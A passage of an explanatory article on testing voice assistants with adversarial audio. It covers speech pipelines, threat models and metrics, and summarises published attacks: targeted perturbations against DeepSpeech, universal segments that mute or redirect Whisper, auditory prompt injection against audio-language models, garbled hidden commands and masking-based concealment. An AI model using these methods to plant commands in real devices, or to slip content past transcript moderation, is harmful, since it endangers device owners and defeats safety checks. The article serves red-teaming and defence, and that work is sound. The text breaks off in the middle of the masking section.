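# Testing and hardening voice assistants with adversarial audio

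## How voice assistants turn sound into actions, and how they are tested

Adversarial audio is sound designed to make a speech system respond differently from a human listener. In a primer for *ERCIM News*, Karla Markert of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied IT security, gives the example of a recording in which a person hears "good morning" but the speech recogniser (the model that turns sound into text) outputs "delete all data". Adversarial audio is usually made by adding a small change (the perturbation) to ordinary speech, music or noise (the carrier). Sometimes the whole sound is artificial, such as a garbled command that people take for noise.

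Attacks on voice assistants are dangerous because of what assistants can do: *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on speech systems, mentions bank transactions and smart door locks as possible targets. A manufacturer might build adversarial sounds to test its own product because ordinary testing will hardly ever turn them up. Apple tests its "Hey Siri" wake phrase for false activations on thousands of hours of podcasts and other recordings, because it wants to estimate rates as low as one false alarm a week. But those recordings contain sounds that occur without an attacker, and are very unlikely to include one that somebody computed for its effect on a particular model. The maker's own testers can build such sounds, which is a form of red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's interests in mind). Otherwise, the maker has to wait for an outsider to do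 so.

### One command, from microphone to action

Suppose someone says "Hey Siri, call the office" to an iPhone from before large language models. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of commands that people cannot hear, divides such a system into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. During capture, air pressure bends a thin membrane in the microphone, which changes an electrical capacitance and produces a signal. An amplifier strengthens this signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of hearing (about 20 kHz), and a converter measures what remains at regular intervals, typically 44,100 times a second. A digital signal can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so nothing above about 22 kHz should survive. Real microphones and amplifiers do not behave exactly this way, and some attacks depend on the difference.

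Next comes the wake-word detector, a small model that runs all the time and responds to one phrase. Apple's version works on 16,000 samples a second. A spectrum analysis turns them into frames, each of which describes about 0.01 seconds of sound, and a neural network takes in about twenty frames at a time. For each moment it outputs probabilities over some twenty classes of speech sound: the successive parts of "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. A further calculation establishes whether the right sounds came in the right order. It keeps a running score F for every position i in the phrase and updates it at each frame t:

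F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for sound i at time t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous one. The score for the last position peaks just after the speaker finishes the phrase, and the phone wakes if that score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold makes the phone miss fewer genuine calls but wake more often by mistake, and Apple tunes it by weighing those two errors against each other. This matters to testers because a sound can score high enough to wake the phone without resembling "Hey Siri" to a person.

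A single high score is not enough to activate the assistant on the iPhone. A larger network re-examines whatever the small one passes, a speaker check compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during set-up, and the main recogniser can still cancel the activation if it transcribes something like "Hey Seriously". In a later account, from the time of iOS 17, Apple describes a further stage that analyses the whole request, including the words after the wake phrase, for signs that nobody was addressing the phone. Other products had fewer checks. When Zhang and colleagues ran their tests, the Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from any voice that was clear and loud.

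Once the phone is awake, the speech recogniser works on the rest of the sentence. Abdullah and colleagues describe the usual steps. The system picks out the segments that contain speech, filters them, and cuts them into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. From each frame it computes a short list of numbers, most often the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients:

1. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in the frame.
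2. A mel filter weights the frequencies roughly as the ear does. The mel scale converts a frequency of f hertz into 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels, so the step from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers about 1,000 mels and the step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 140.
3. A logarithm imitates the way perceived loudness grows with intensity.
4. A cosine transform compresses the result, and the system keeps only the components that carry most of the information.

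Human experts wrote these steps by hand rather than having the model learn them. The steps only approximate human hearing, and Abdullah and colleagues point out that a family of attacks exploits differences between the ear and the feature extraction and depends little on the model that uses the features.

A neural network then outputs, for every frame, a probability for each character. Turning these probabilities into words takes a decoding step, because people speak at different speeds and a single letter may stretch over several frames. DeepSpeech, the recogniser attacked in Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), deletes repeated characters and then deletes a special blank symbol (–). The frame sequence "l l o – c c k" becomes "lock", and so do many other sequences. Some recognisers, such as Kaldi, instead use one trained model to turn sound into phonemes (the distinct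 sound units of a language) and another to turn phonemes into likely words. Markert notes that adversarial audio works against both designs.

The phone now has the text "call the office" and must find the matching operation. Classic assistants did this rigidly. According to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, the original Alexa relied on pattern matching and intent classification, and developers had to anticipate exact phrases and maintain long lists of them. This rigidity annoyed users, but it also limited attackers to predefined actions.

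Alexa+, which Amazon launched in 2025 as Alexa's successor, loosens that limit. Amazon says its language models can chain calls to outside services, so one request can have the assistant book a restaurant table and then text a friend about it. Amazon says the assistant can also operate websites as a person would. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports that every Prime subscriber now gets it free. A wrong transcript at the start of such a chain can plausibly have larger effects than it could in 2016.

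### Assistants that take in sound directly

In what researchers call a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a language model receives the text. Alexa seems to have kept this arrangement at least for a time, since Amazon has described a rebuilt speech-recognition engine that used large models. An audio-language model takes in the sound itself, without a separate transcription step. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into multimodal models, which process audio alongside text but still rely mostly on text to follow instructions, and audio-native models, in which the audio representations take part directly in reasoning and generation.

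These models also differ in how they take in sound. With discrete tokens, an encoder computes features for each short stretch of audio and replaces them with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The language model then treats the entry's number much like a word. With continuous features, an adapter projects the encoder's output into the space where the model represents text, without rounding it to a codebook entry. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also describes a hybrid form that feeds in both.

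Rounding to a codebook entry makes the output jump, so it has no useful gradient (the slopes that show how each small change to the input would shift the output). A tester who wants to optimise a sound against a discrete-token model has to find a way around this. It is less clear whether discrete tokens or continuous features are safer. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which tokens may drop acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those cues and leave more room for attack. This is a reasonable expectation, but the evidence for it is limited. Aloufi and colleagues conclude that a model's safety is closely tied to how it integrates sound, but both models they tested, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, take continuous input, so their experiment does not compare the two forms. Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack succeeded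 against all 13 models they tried, across different input designs.

### What defines a test

Two tests of the same assistant can give opposite results and both be correct, because the testers may have assumed different attackers. These attackers can differ in what they know about the assistant, how their sound reaches it, and whom they impersonate.

In a white-box test, the tester knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box test, the tester can only send sounds and observe the responses. Abdullah and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge and a "no-box" category for someone who cannot even query the system, such as a caller who wants to confuse a phone-surveillance transcriber. Black-box tests also vary in how much the system returns. A tester can judge whether the last change helped much more easily from "LOCK 90%, LOOK 7%, LOKK 3%"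 than from "LOCK" alone. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) put the number of queries needed for an accurate gradient estimate at 1,000 or more, and commercial services restrict heavy querying. A company's own red team can run white-box tests on a product that outsiders can only query, but its results then apply to an attacker who knows more than most real ones do. That difference in knowledge may be small for products built on openly released models.

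Readers of headline numbers most easily miss the assumption about how the audio reaches the system. A tester can give the system a file, which preserves every sample of the perturbation. Over the air, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it, so background noise, echoes from walls and furniture, and the characteristics of both devices alter the signal. A phone line adds compression, lost packets and jitter. Abdullah and colleagues treat an attack that survives air or telephony as much stronger than one that works only as a file. This is clearly right for a smart speaker, but less clearly so for an audio-language model. People upload recordings to these assistants, let them follow online meetings, or run agents that fetch audio from web pages, and in several of these cases an attacker would supply a file.

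The tester may act as the user or as a third party. A user who wants forbidden content tries a spoken jailbreak, which is audio that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The user controls the entire input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in audio that the user then gives to the assistant, such as a song to identify or a meeting to transcribe. This is harder because the tester controls only the recording, has to guess what the user will ask about it, and must keep the user from noticing anything. Attacks on classic assistants nearly always assume a third party too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who cannot touch the device or ask its owner to do anything, but who can leave a small loudspeaker nearby.

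### Counting successes and measuring loudness

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce the exact output the tester chose. Targeted attacks are much harder, and some targets are easier to reach than others. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that pushing "lock" to "clock" may be easier than pushing it to "open". The success rate is the share of attempts that produced the intended wrong behaviour, and it depends heavily on what counts as success. Carlini and Wagner accepted only an exact match with the target phrase, with no misspellings or extra letters. A study that accepts near misses will report a higher rate for the same sounds. Audio-language models often have no single correct string to match, so a person or another model has to judge whether the attack produced the intended harmful response.

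Word error rate gives partial credit. It counts the words that a recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference text (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If the reference is "unlock the front door" and the output is "lock the door", the word error rate is 50%, because there is one substitution and one deletion in four words. In an untargeted test, the reference is what the speaker really said, and a high rate means the attack succeeded. In a targeted test, the reference may instead be the attacker's phrase, in which case a low rate means success. The measure ignores meaning, so "lock" for "unlock" counts as only one wrong word even though it reverses the assistant's action.

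Two further measures describe how strong the perturbation is. The signal-to-noise ratio compares average power over the clip:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(power of carrier / power of perturbation)

A higher value means a weaker perturbation. Carlini and Wagner instead compared peaks. They converted the largest sample value in each signal to decibels (20 · log₁₀ of the value) and subtracted the carrier's level from the perturbation's. The resulting relative loudness is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the carrier.

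Their first method needed a mean perturbation of −31 dB. Dividing by 20 and raising ten to that power gives 10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028, so the perturbation's highest peak is about 2.8% of the carrier's. If the speech peaks at a sample value of 10,000, the added sound peaks at about 280. The level varied widely, with a 95% interval from −15 dB (nearly 18% of the carrier's peak) to −45 dB (about 0.6%). A single sharp click raises the peak but barely changes the average power, while a steady faint hiss does the reverse. Only tests with listeners can show whether a person would notice either one.

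### The test-and-repair cycle

To improve a product with adversarial audio, its maker first chooses a threat, such as a video soundtrack that makes a smart speaker in the same room open a door. Testers build sounds for that threat and measure how often they work under the delivery conditions it implies. Engineers then try a repair, such as an input filter, a detector for suspicious sounds, or adversarial training, in which the model trains on the sounds that caused its errors, paired with the correct answers. The testers then attack the repair. This adaptive attack matters most, because a defence that stops earlier sounds may do nothing against sounds designed to get past it. Markert describes adversarial training as a repeated cycle of computing examples and retraining, and warns that it takes a lot of computation. Testers keep the sounds that worked and replay them against each later version,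 since a new model can bring back an old fault. Outsiders can also supply sounds, as Chen and colleagues did when they sent working attack samples to Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure.

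## Laboratory attacks with full access to the speech recogniser

A tester who has the recogniser's parameters can build adversarial audio with gradient descent, the same procedure that developers use to train the recogniser. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its output matches the correct transcripts. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and instead adjusts a recording until the output matches a phrase the tester has chosen. A five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second contains 80,000 numbers to adjust. For each one, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it slightly would bring the output closer to the target phrase. The program shifts every sample a little in the direction that helps, runs the recogniser again, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this up to several thousand times.

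It is hard to measure whether a small change to the sound brings the transcript closer to the attacker's goal. Transcripts change in jumps, so almost any tiny change to the sound leaves the transcript unchanged, and there is no slope to follow. Word error rate has the same problem. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook AI Research and Bar-Ilan University, used a smooth substitute. It multiplied the word error rate by a factor that rises gradually as the network's score for its own output increases relative to its score for the correct transcript. This worked well for garbling speech. On 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, its smallest perturbation caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack that used the recogniser's ordinary training loss.

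Cisse and colleagues' attack worked much less well when they wanted a particular output. They tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". If the target sounded very different from the original, the recogniser made mistakes, but they didn't necessarily resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on the vision systems they had also attacked.

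### Choosing the exact transcript

A few months later, Carlini and Wagner removed this limit for Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. Call the original recording x, the perturbation δ and the target phrase t. Ideally, the tester wants the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly t. Since an exact match gives gradient descent nothing to follow, they replaced it with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ no louder than a limit τ

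The first term is the sum of the squared sample values of the perturbation, so it favours quiet changes. The second term measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target phrase, and c sets the weight of this term relative to the first.

For the loss they took the one that DeepSpeech's developers use in training, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). As in the "lock" example above, many frame sequences reduce to the same phrase. CTC multiplies the frame probabilities along each sequence that reduces to the target, adds up the products to get P(t), and takes the negative logarithm:

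loss = −ln P(t)

Suppose a recording has only two frames, and the recogniser can output only the letter "a" or the blank (–) in each. The target is "a". At first the network assigns "a" a probability of 0.1 in each frame and the blank 0.9. The tester then alters the sound to raise the probability of "a" in the first frame to 0.6.

| Frame sequence | Output | Probability before | Probability after |
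|---|---|---|---|
| a a | "a" | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| a – | "a" | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| – a | "a" | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| – – | nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Before the change, P("a") is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19, the loss is 1.66, and the recogniser outputs nothing. Afterwards, P("a") is 0.64, the loss is 0.45, and the recogniser outputs "a". The loss also changes when an adjustment is too small to alter the output. For example, raising the probability of "a" in the first frame from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers the loss slightly, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow.

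A tester can change the frame probabilities only by changing the audio. The program therefore computes how the loss depends on the frame probabilities, how those depend on the network's input features, and how the features depend on each audio sample. Earlier attackers had struggled to optimise through the feature extraction. Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole chain and adjusted the complete clip at once.

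The limit τ is used because directly minimising the perturbation's peak tends to make the optimiser oscillate around a solution without settling. Carlini and Wagner began with a generous limit, which makes the target phrase easy to reach. Once they had a working sound, they lowered the limit and continued from that sound, repeating this until they could find no solution. They allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps. Building one sound took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card, or a few minutes per sound when they built ten at once.

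They used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, and picked ten incorrect target phrases at random for each. In all 1,000 cases, the recogniser's transcription matched the target phrase exactly. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the carrier's peak.

### Making the perturbation quieter

CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. In the toy case the output is already "a" when the first frame reaches 0.6, but raising that frame to 0.9 would cut the loss further, from 0.45 to 0.09. So the optimiser has a reason to go on altering a sound that already works. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the frame sequence from a first successful attack, held it fixed, and scored each frame separately:

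frame loss = max(0, highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol)

(Their printed formula reverses the two scores, which contradicts their explanation.) If the fixed sequence is "a –", both toy frames have a loss of zero once the first reaches 0.6, and further optimisation can go towards making the perturbation quieter. They also gave each frame its own weight c, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest one.

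This brought the mean down to −38 dB, about 1.3% of the carrier's peak. But it guaranteed success only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame and reduces that one sequence. A beam-search decoder considers several frame sequences together, so its output can differ. If "a" has a probability of 0.4 in both toy frames, the greedy decoder picks the blank twice and outputs nothing, although the sequences for "a" add up to 0.64. Against beam search, the quieter sounds often produced a transcription closer to the target than to the original, but not the exact phrase. The −31 dB and −38 dB results come from attacks on different decoders, and a tester should use the same decoder as the product.

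Carlini and Wagner also varied the starting sound and the target:

| Starting sound | Output | Mean level relative to the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Chosen phrase | −31 dB |
| Speech | Chosen phrase, greedy decoder only | −38 dB |
| Speech | 50 characters for every second of audio | −18 dB |
| Classical music | Chosen phrase | −20 dB |
| Speech | Nothing | below −45 dB |

DeepSpeech produces one symbol per frame, so it can output at most fifty characters a second. Each additional character in the target phrase increased the perturbation by roughly 0.1 dB. Hiding a phrase in music clips that contained no speech took 20,000 steps and a perturbation whose peak was about a tenth of the music's. Deleting speech was the easiest attack. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why long recordings are easier to redirect than short ones, because the attacker can silence the unwanted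 sounds and keep those that fit the target, whereas a short clip may not contain the right sounds.

These experiments establish that DeepSpeech had a serious weakness under conditions about as favourable as an attacker could hope for, but not that anyone could exploit it on a device in a room. Carlini and Wagner's sounds stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, or when even a little random noise was added to the file. Making sounds that survived such noise raised the perturbation by about 10 dB, and making sounds that survived MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. Later testers simulated rooms during the optimisation so that the sounds would survive playback. Even so, *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports sounds that worked through the air but that people still noticed as noise.

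A negative result from this kind of test also needs careful interpretation. One step along the gradient is enough to fool many image classifiers, but Carlini and Wagner found that it could only garble DeepSpeech's output. It could not produce a chosen phrase, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off. A tester who had tried only the one-step method might have wrongly concluded that DeepSpeech was safe from targeted attacks.

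### Whisper and the limits of ordinary robustness

DeepSpeech is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a more relevant target because developers have built it into many applications and anyone can download its parameters.

Whisper's encoder turns the sound into a series of internal representations, and its decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than one character per frame. Each token depends on the sound and on the tokens before it. An attacker can therefore replace the CTC loss with the negative log probability of each token in the target phrase. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's method in this way and at first had trouble fooling the model, again partly because of a fault in the attack. The first token was particularly hard to change, so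 they doubled its weight in the loss.

Olivier and Raj used the target sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and they too required an exact match. Success ranged from 9 of 17 clips for the small multilingual model to all 17 for the base English-only model, with 14 for the largest model. Seventeen clips are too few to rank the models reliably. The perturbations also had to be louder for the larger multilingual models, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB for the largest against 41.3 dB for the smallest English-only model. Olivier and Raj state that they counted only attacks above 30 dB, but the averages for the medium and large multilingual models are below that, so those two success rates may be somewhat too high.

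The stronger evidence comes from their untargeted attacks, on 75 clips. The largest Whisper model normally got 1.6% of words wrong. White noise as powerful as the speech itself raised this to 32.6%. A computed perturbation raised it slightly more, to 34.1%, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, so it had only one ten-thousandth of the speech's power. Training on a very large and varied set of recordings had made Whisper robust to ordinary noise, and it clearly beat a conventional recogniser that Olivier and Raj also tested in those conditions. Against untargeted attacks, a Whisper model of similar size did no better than that recogniser. For a manufacturer, good results in noisy kitchens and cars are therefore weak evidence of robustness to adversarial audio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of later work on large speech models.

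Multilingual versions of Whisper first identify the language being spoken, which gives attackers another weak point. Olivier and Raj attacked only that identification, using 30 gradient steps and a perturbation at 45 dB. When they made the medium model misidentify Armenian or Lithuanian as another language, its word error rate rose above 100%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. Accuracy fell less for English and Italian, probably because Whisper's training data contained much more of both.

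### One sound for every recording

All the attacks described so far need a new optimisation for each recording. On Whisper's medium model, Olivier and Raj's targeted attack took about 25 minutes per clip on a data-centre graphics processor. A universal perturbation avoids this. The attacker computes one sound in advance and reuses it on speech that the optimiser never saw. Olivier and Raj built one against Whisper's language detector using 70 sentences, and it added 20 to 40 percentage points to the word error rate across their test languages.

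Their perturbation still had to run alongside the speech. *GhostPrefix* (2026) points out that two earlier universal attacks had to cover the entire speech signal and so cannot be used against systems that process speech as it arrives. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead put a 0.64-second segment before the speech and left the speech unchanged.

Their attack depends on how Whisper stops. Its vocabulary includes a special end-of-text marker, and the decoder finishes as soon as it outputs that marker. Raina and colleagues looked for a segment s that makes the marker the most likely first token for any recording xⱼ that follows:

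maximise the product over all training recordings j of P(first token = end-of-text | s followed by xⱼ)

The segment is 10,240 audio samples long. The researchers optimised it on 2,864 LibriSpeech clips, capping its amplitude to keep it quieter than typical speech, and tested it on 2,939 others. They made a separate segment in this way for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. With the segment in front, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the test clips produced an empty transcript, depending on the model. A random segment of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long clips, and even then it made the transcripts much shorter. For the medium model, the segment cut the average transcript of these failed clips from 43 words to 25.

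The segments also worked on other kinds of English speech, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, where they muted at least 92% of clips. They worked less well when the same model was translating. The segment for the tiny model still muted more than 94% of clips, but the one for the medium model muted only 10.5% of French clips and 50.7% of German ones.

The muting segments did not transfer between Whisper models. Those built for tiny or medium had a success rate of 0% on every other size tested. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end-of-text marker having no sound. Every Whisper model represents a spoken word such as "zoo" close to similar-sounding tokens, but each places the marker somewhere different, so an attacker has to find a separate artificial sound for each model. Optimising against several models together helped only in part. One segment muted the English-only tiny and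 base models on 98% to 99% of clips but never muted the English-only small model, although it had been optimised against that model too.

An attacker therefore has to know which version of Whisper a product runs, or prepare several segments. Preparing them takes little computing time: a segment for the medium model took 8.4 hours on one graphics processor, and one for the tiny model took less than half an hour. Raina and colleagues did not test the largest Whisper model. When they shortened the segment, the larger models they tested became harder to mute.

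An assistant that transcribes nothing will usually fail to respond, which is only a nuisance. Muting matters more in a moderation system that searches transcripts for hate speech, because an uploader could evade the search by putting the segment at the start of a video. This attack needs no loudspeaker, so a test with audio files closely resembles real use. A speaker could also use the segment to prevent automatic transcription of a private recording, which the researchers present as a possible benefit.

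Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, then used the same technique to change what the model does. An application tells Whisper whether to transcribe or translate by giving its decoder a task marker, which someone who supplies only audio cannot touch. The two researchers ran the medium model in translation mode to collect English translations. They then optimised a segment that made those translations the most likely output while the model was in transcription mode. On French speech, the results depended heavily on how long and loud they allowed the segment to be:

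| Length of segment | Amplitude cap | Mean probability that the output was English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% |

Digital audio samples conventionally range from −1 to 1, so a cap of 2.0 is effectively no cap. The 98% figure therefore applies to five seconds of noise that could be very loud, which a person in the room would be unlikely to miss. The loudness might not matter in an uploaded file that nobody listens to.

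Raina and Gales also found that the attack either worked completely on a clip or failed completely, so a weaker segment switched fewer clips but did not produce half-translated ones. With the strong segment, German, Russian and Korean speech also came out as English more than 95% of the time. The translations were worse than those from Whisper's normal translation mode, which a tester who checked only the output language would have missed. For Russian speech, 167 outputs began with the phrase "however, it is clear that", which appeared only once without the attack.

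*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to Qwen2-Audio, one of the audio-language models described above. This attack also relies on access to the model's weights, and how well it would work without them is still unknown.

### Attacking speech that has not happened yet

A universal sound can be prepared in advance but cannot adapt to what the speaker is saying. An attack optimised for a particular clip does adapt, but a live speaker has moved on by the time the optimisation finishes. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to combine some of the advantages of both by predicting the speaker's next few words.

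Their system listens to the first one to four seconds of an utterance and transcribes them with the recogniser under attack. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then predicts up to 15 more tokens. A separate network uses the audio so far, its transcript and the predicted words to generate a three-second perturbation in a single pass. The researchers trained this network with gradients from that recogniser, so the attack is still white-box, but the compute-intensive optimisation happens beforehand. The attack is meant to garble the transcript, and the attacker cannot choose the resulting text.

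The attack targeted wav2vec 2.0 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, which allows a perturbation with 1% of the speech's power. After one second of listening, it raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%. An otherwise identical attack without text input raised it to 15.2%.

The headline figure assumes that the perturbation starts immediately after the listening period, but Xie and colleagues report that their system takes 0.6 seconds on average to generate it. With a half-second delay, the word error rate was 16.3%, lower than the 19.6% for the version without text. Across all their listening times, delays of half a second or one second gave error rates between 11% and 21%. These are still well above 2%, but the advantage from language prediction becomes smaller and less consistent with a delay.

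It is also unclear whether prediction explains the advantage. When the researchers replaced the predicted words with a transcript of what the victim actually said in the next three seconds, the attack got weaker in 9 of 12 settings. If the advantage came from knowing the coming words, the real words should have helped at least as much as a guess. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast does not have to match what the person says to help the attack. Having some text input apparently helps the generator, but their experiments do not establish why.

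The perturbations partly worked on HuBERT, a recogniser with a similar design, where they raised the word error rate to as much as 19%. On Whisper-small, they left it within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Whisper-small is still vulnerable, since Olivier and Raj raised its error rate to 61.5% with a much quieter perturbation computed from its own gradients. But a white-box attack that works on one design can fail on another, which matters for anyone attacking a commercial system as a black box. Xie and colleagues did not test their attack through the air, although an attack on live speech would normally have to work that way.

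### Effects on the speaker check

If an assistant checks who is speaking, a sound that produces the right command might still fail because it no longer resembles the owner's voice. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, using Carlini and Wagner's method on DeepSpeech. They tried to turn each recording from 109 English speakers into 16 target phrases, from "yes" to long tongue-twisting sentences. Two speaker-recognition models then compared the altered recordings with the originals, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one stranger in a thousand.

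Both models still matched every altered recording of "yes" and "open the door" to the right person. For "call emergency services", they matched 97% and 98%. The rates fell to 44% and 72% for one very long sentence, though those results cover only 81 speakers. Dar and colleagues present this drop as an additional harm, since an attack on the transcript can also damage speaker recognition. The short phrases seem more worrying for a voice assistant, because an attacker who wants a door open needs only a few words. If the attacker alters a recording of the owner, a speaker check may well accept it.

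The researchers link the drift to particular sounds as well as to length. Phrases full of hissing consonants such as "s" and "sh" tended to be less stable than phrases rich in vowels. But the perturbations also varied in strength between phrases, and louder ones went with more drift. Some of the apparent effect of phonetics may therefore be due to noise, and separating the two would require comparing different phrases at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

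## Whether people hear the hidden command

Carlini and Wagner measured how quiet their perturbations were in decibels, but that does not establish what a listener would notice or understand. Someone near a smart speaker might understand the hidden command and cancel it, notice an odd noise without understanding it, or notice nothing. Researchers call a command "hidden" in the last two cases, although one that nobody can understand may still attract attention. Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, classifies attacks by what people perceive rather than by technique, because she expects those categories to outlast particular technical weaknesses.

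### Commands garbled beyond understanding

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues tried to make sounds that a phone would obey but a person could not understand. (The title is a phrase that Google Now, then Google's assistant, often mistook for "OK Google".) They computed the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of a spoken command, then reversed the calculation to produce sound. This sound kept most of the information the recogniser used but lost much of what helps people understand speech. The researchers could control how much was lost by varying four settings, including the frame length and the number of coefficients.

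Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidate sounds each and kept 105. They then narrowed these down with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, favouring the sounds the workers found hardest to understand. Every selected sound worked on a Samsung Galaxy S4 with loudspeakers about 30 cm away in a fairly quiet room.

In the main test, researchers asked workers to transcribe what they heard and paid a small bonus for correct answers. More than 95% transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. For the garbled version, the researchers collected 153 transcriptions, including "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back". The median transcription needed as many phoneme corrections as the phrase has phonemes. The gap between the clear and garbled versions was smaller for longer commands, where context helped, and more people could guess "facebook.com" than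 "xkcd.com". Vaidya and colleagues accepted that people would hear these sounds but assumed, without testing it, that office workers ignore the occasional unexplained electronic noise.

A year later, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the attack under harder conditions in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016). They played commands to an Android phone and an iPhone from about three metres away, with background noise 15 dB below the command. Workers again transcribed the sounds, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command. "Activate airplane functionality" therefore counted as understanding "turn on airplane mode".

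| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, garbled | People, clear | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack clearly worked for "OK Google". For "call 911", people understood the garbled version better than the phones did. The researchers had thought this sound was unintelligible, and they suggest that American listeners may have recognised the phrase because it is so familiar. Testers evidently can't rely on their own ears to decide whether a command is hidden.

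With full access to the recogniser, Carlini and colleagues made commands that were much harder for people to understand. They targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that did not use a neural network. A phoneme in normal speech may last a dozen frames, but Sphinx needed only about four, so they compressed the command until people could no longer follow it. The researchers judged that only one of 377 listeners' transcriptions of these commands had the right meaning, compared with 74% for clear speech. Sphinx recognised one of the commands, which had taken 32 hours to build, in 82 of 100 plays at half a metre with almost no background noise.

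These workers knew that the clips contained altered speech, so they were more likely than a passer-by to understand it. In a further test, the researchers placed a garbled command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of people tried to transcribe it. Most listeners apparently took the command for noise, though they may still have heard it.

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), by Yakura and Sakuma, tested separately whether people noticed adversarial audio and whether they understood it. 25 people listened to each of six adversarial clips three times. They first said whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words once they knew that a voice was present, and finally which of eight phrases the clip contained. For five of the clips, only one or two people picked the right phrase. Random guessing would give about three, so these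 listeners probably understood nothing. They could still have noticed the noise, so the first question was needed to test that.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

To keep people from noticing anything, attackers turned to frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 encoders calculate which details will be masked and remove them to save space. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where a perturbation would go unheard.

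The calculation produces a masking threshold, which is the level below which an added sound should be inaudible at a given frequency and moment. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, computed it as follows:

1. Cut the carrier into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (0.128 seconds at their sampling rate) and measure the power in each of 1,025 narrow frequency bins. Scale the values so that the loudest bin in the window is at 96 dB.
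2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are the loudest in their neighbourhood.
3. Around each masker, raise the threshold by an amount that falls off towards higher and lower frequencies.
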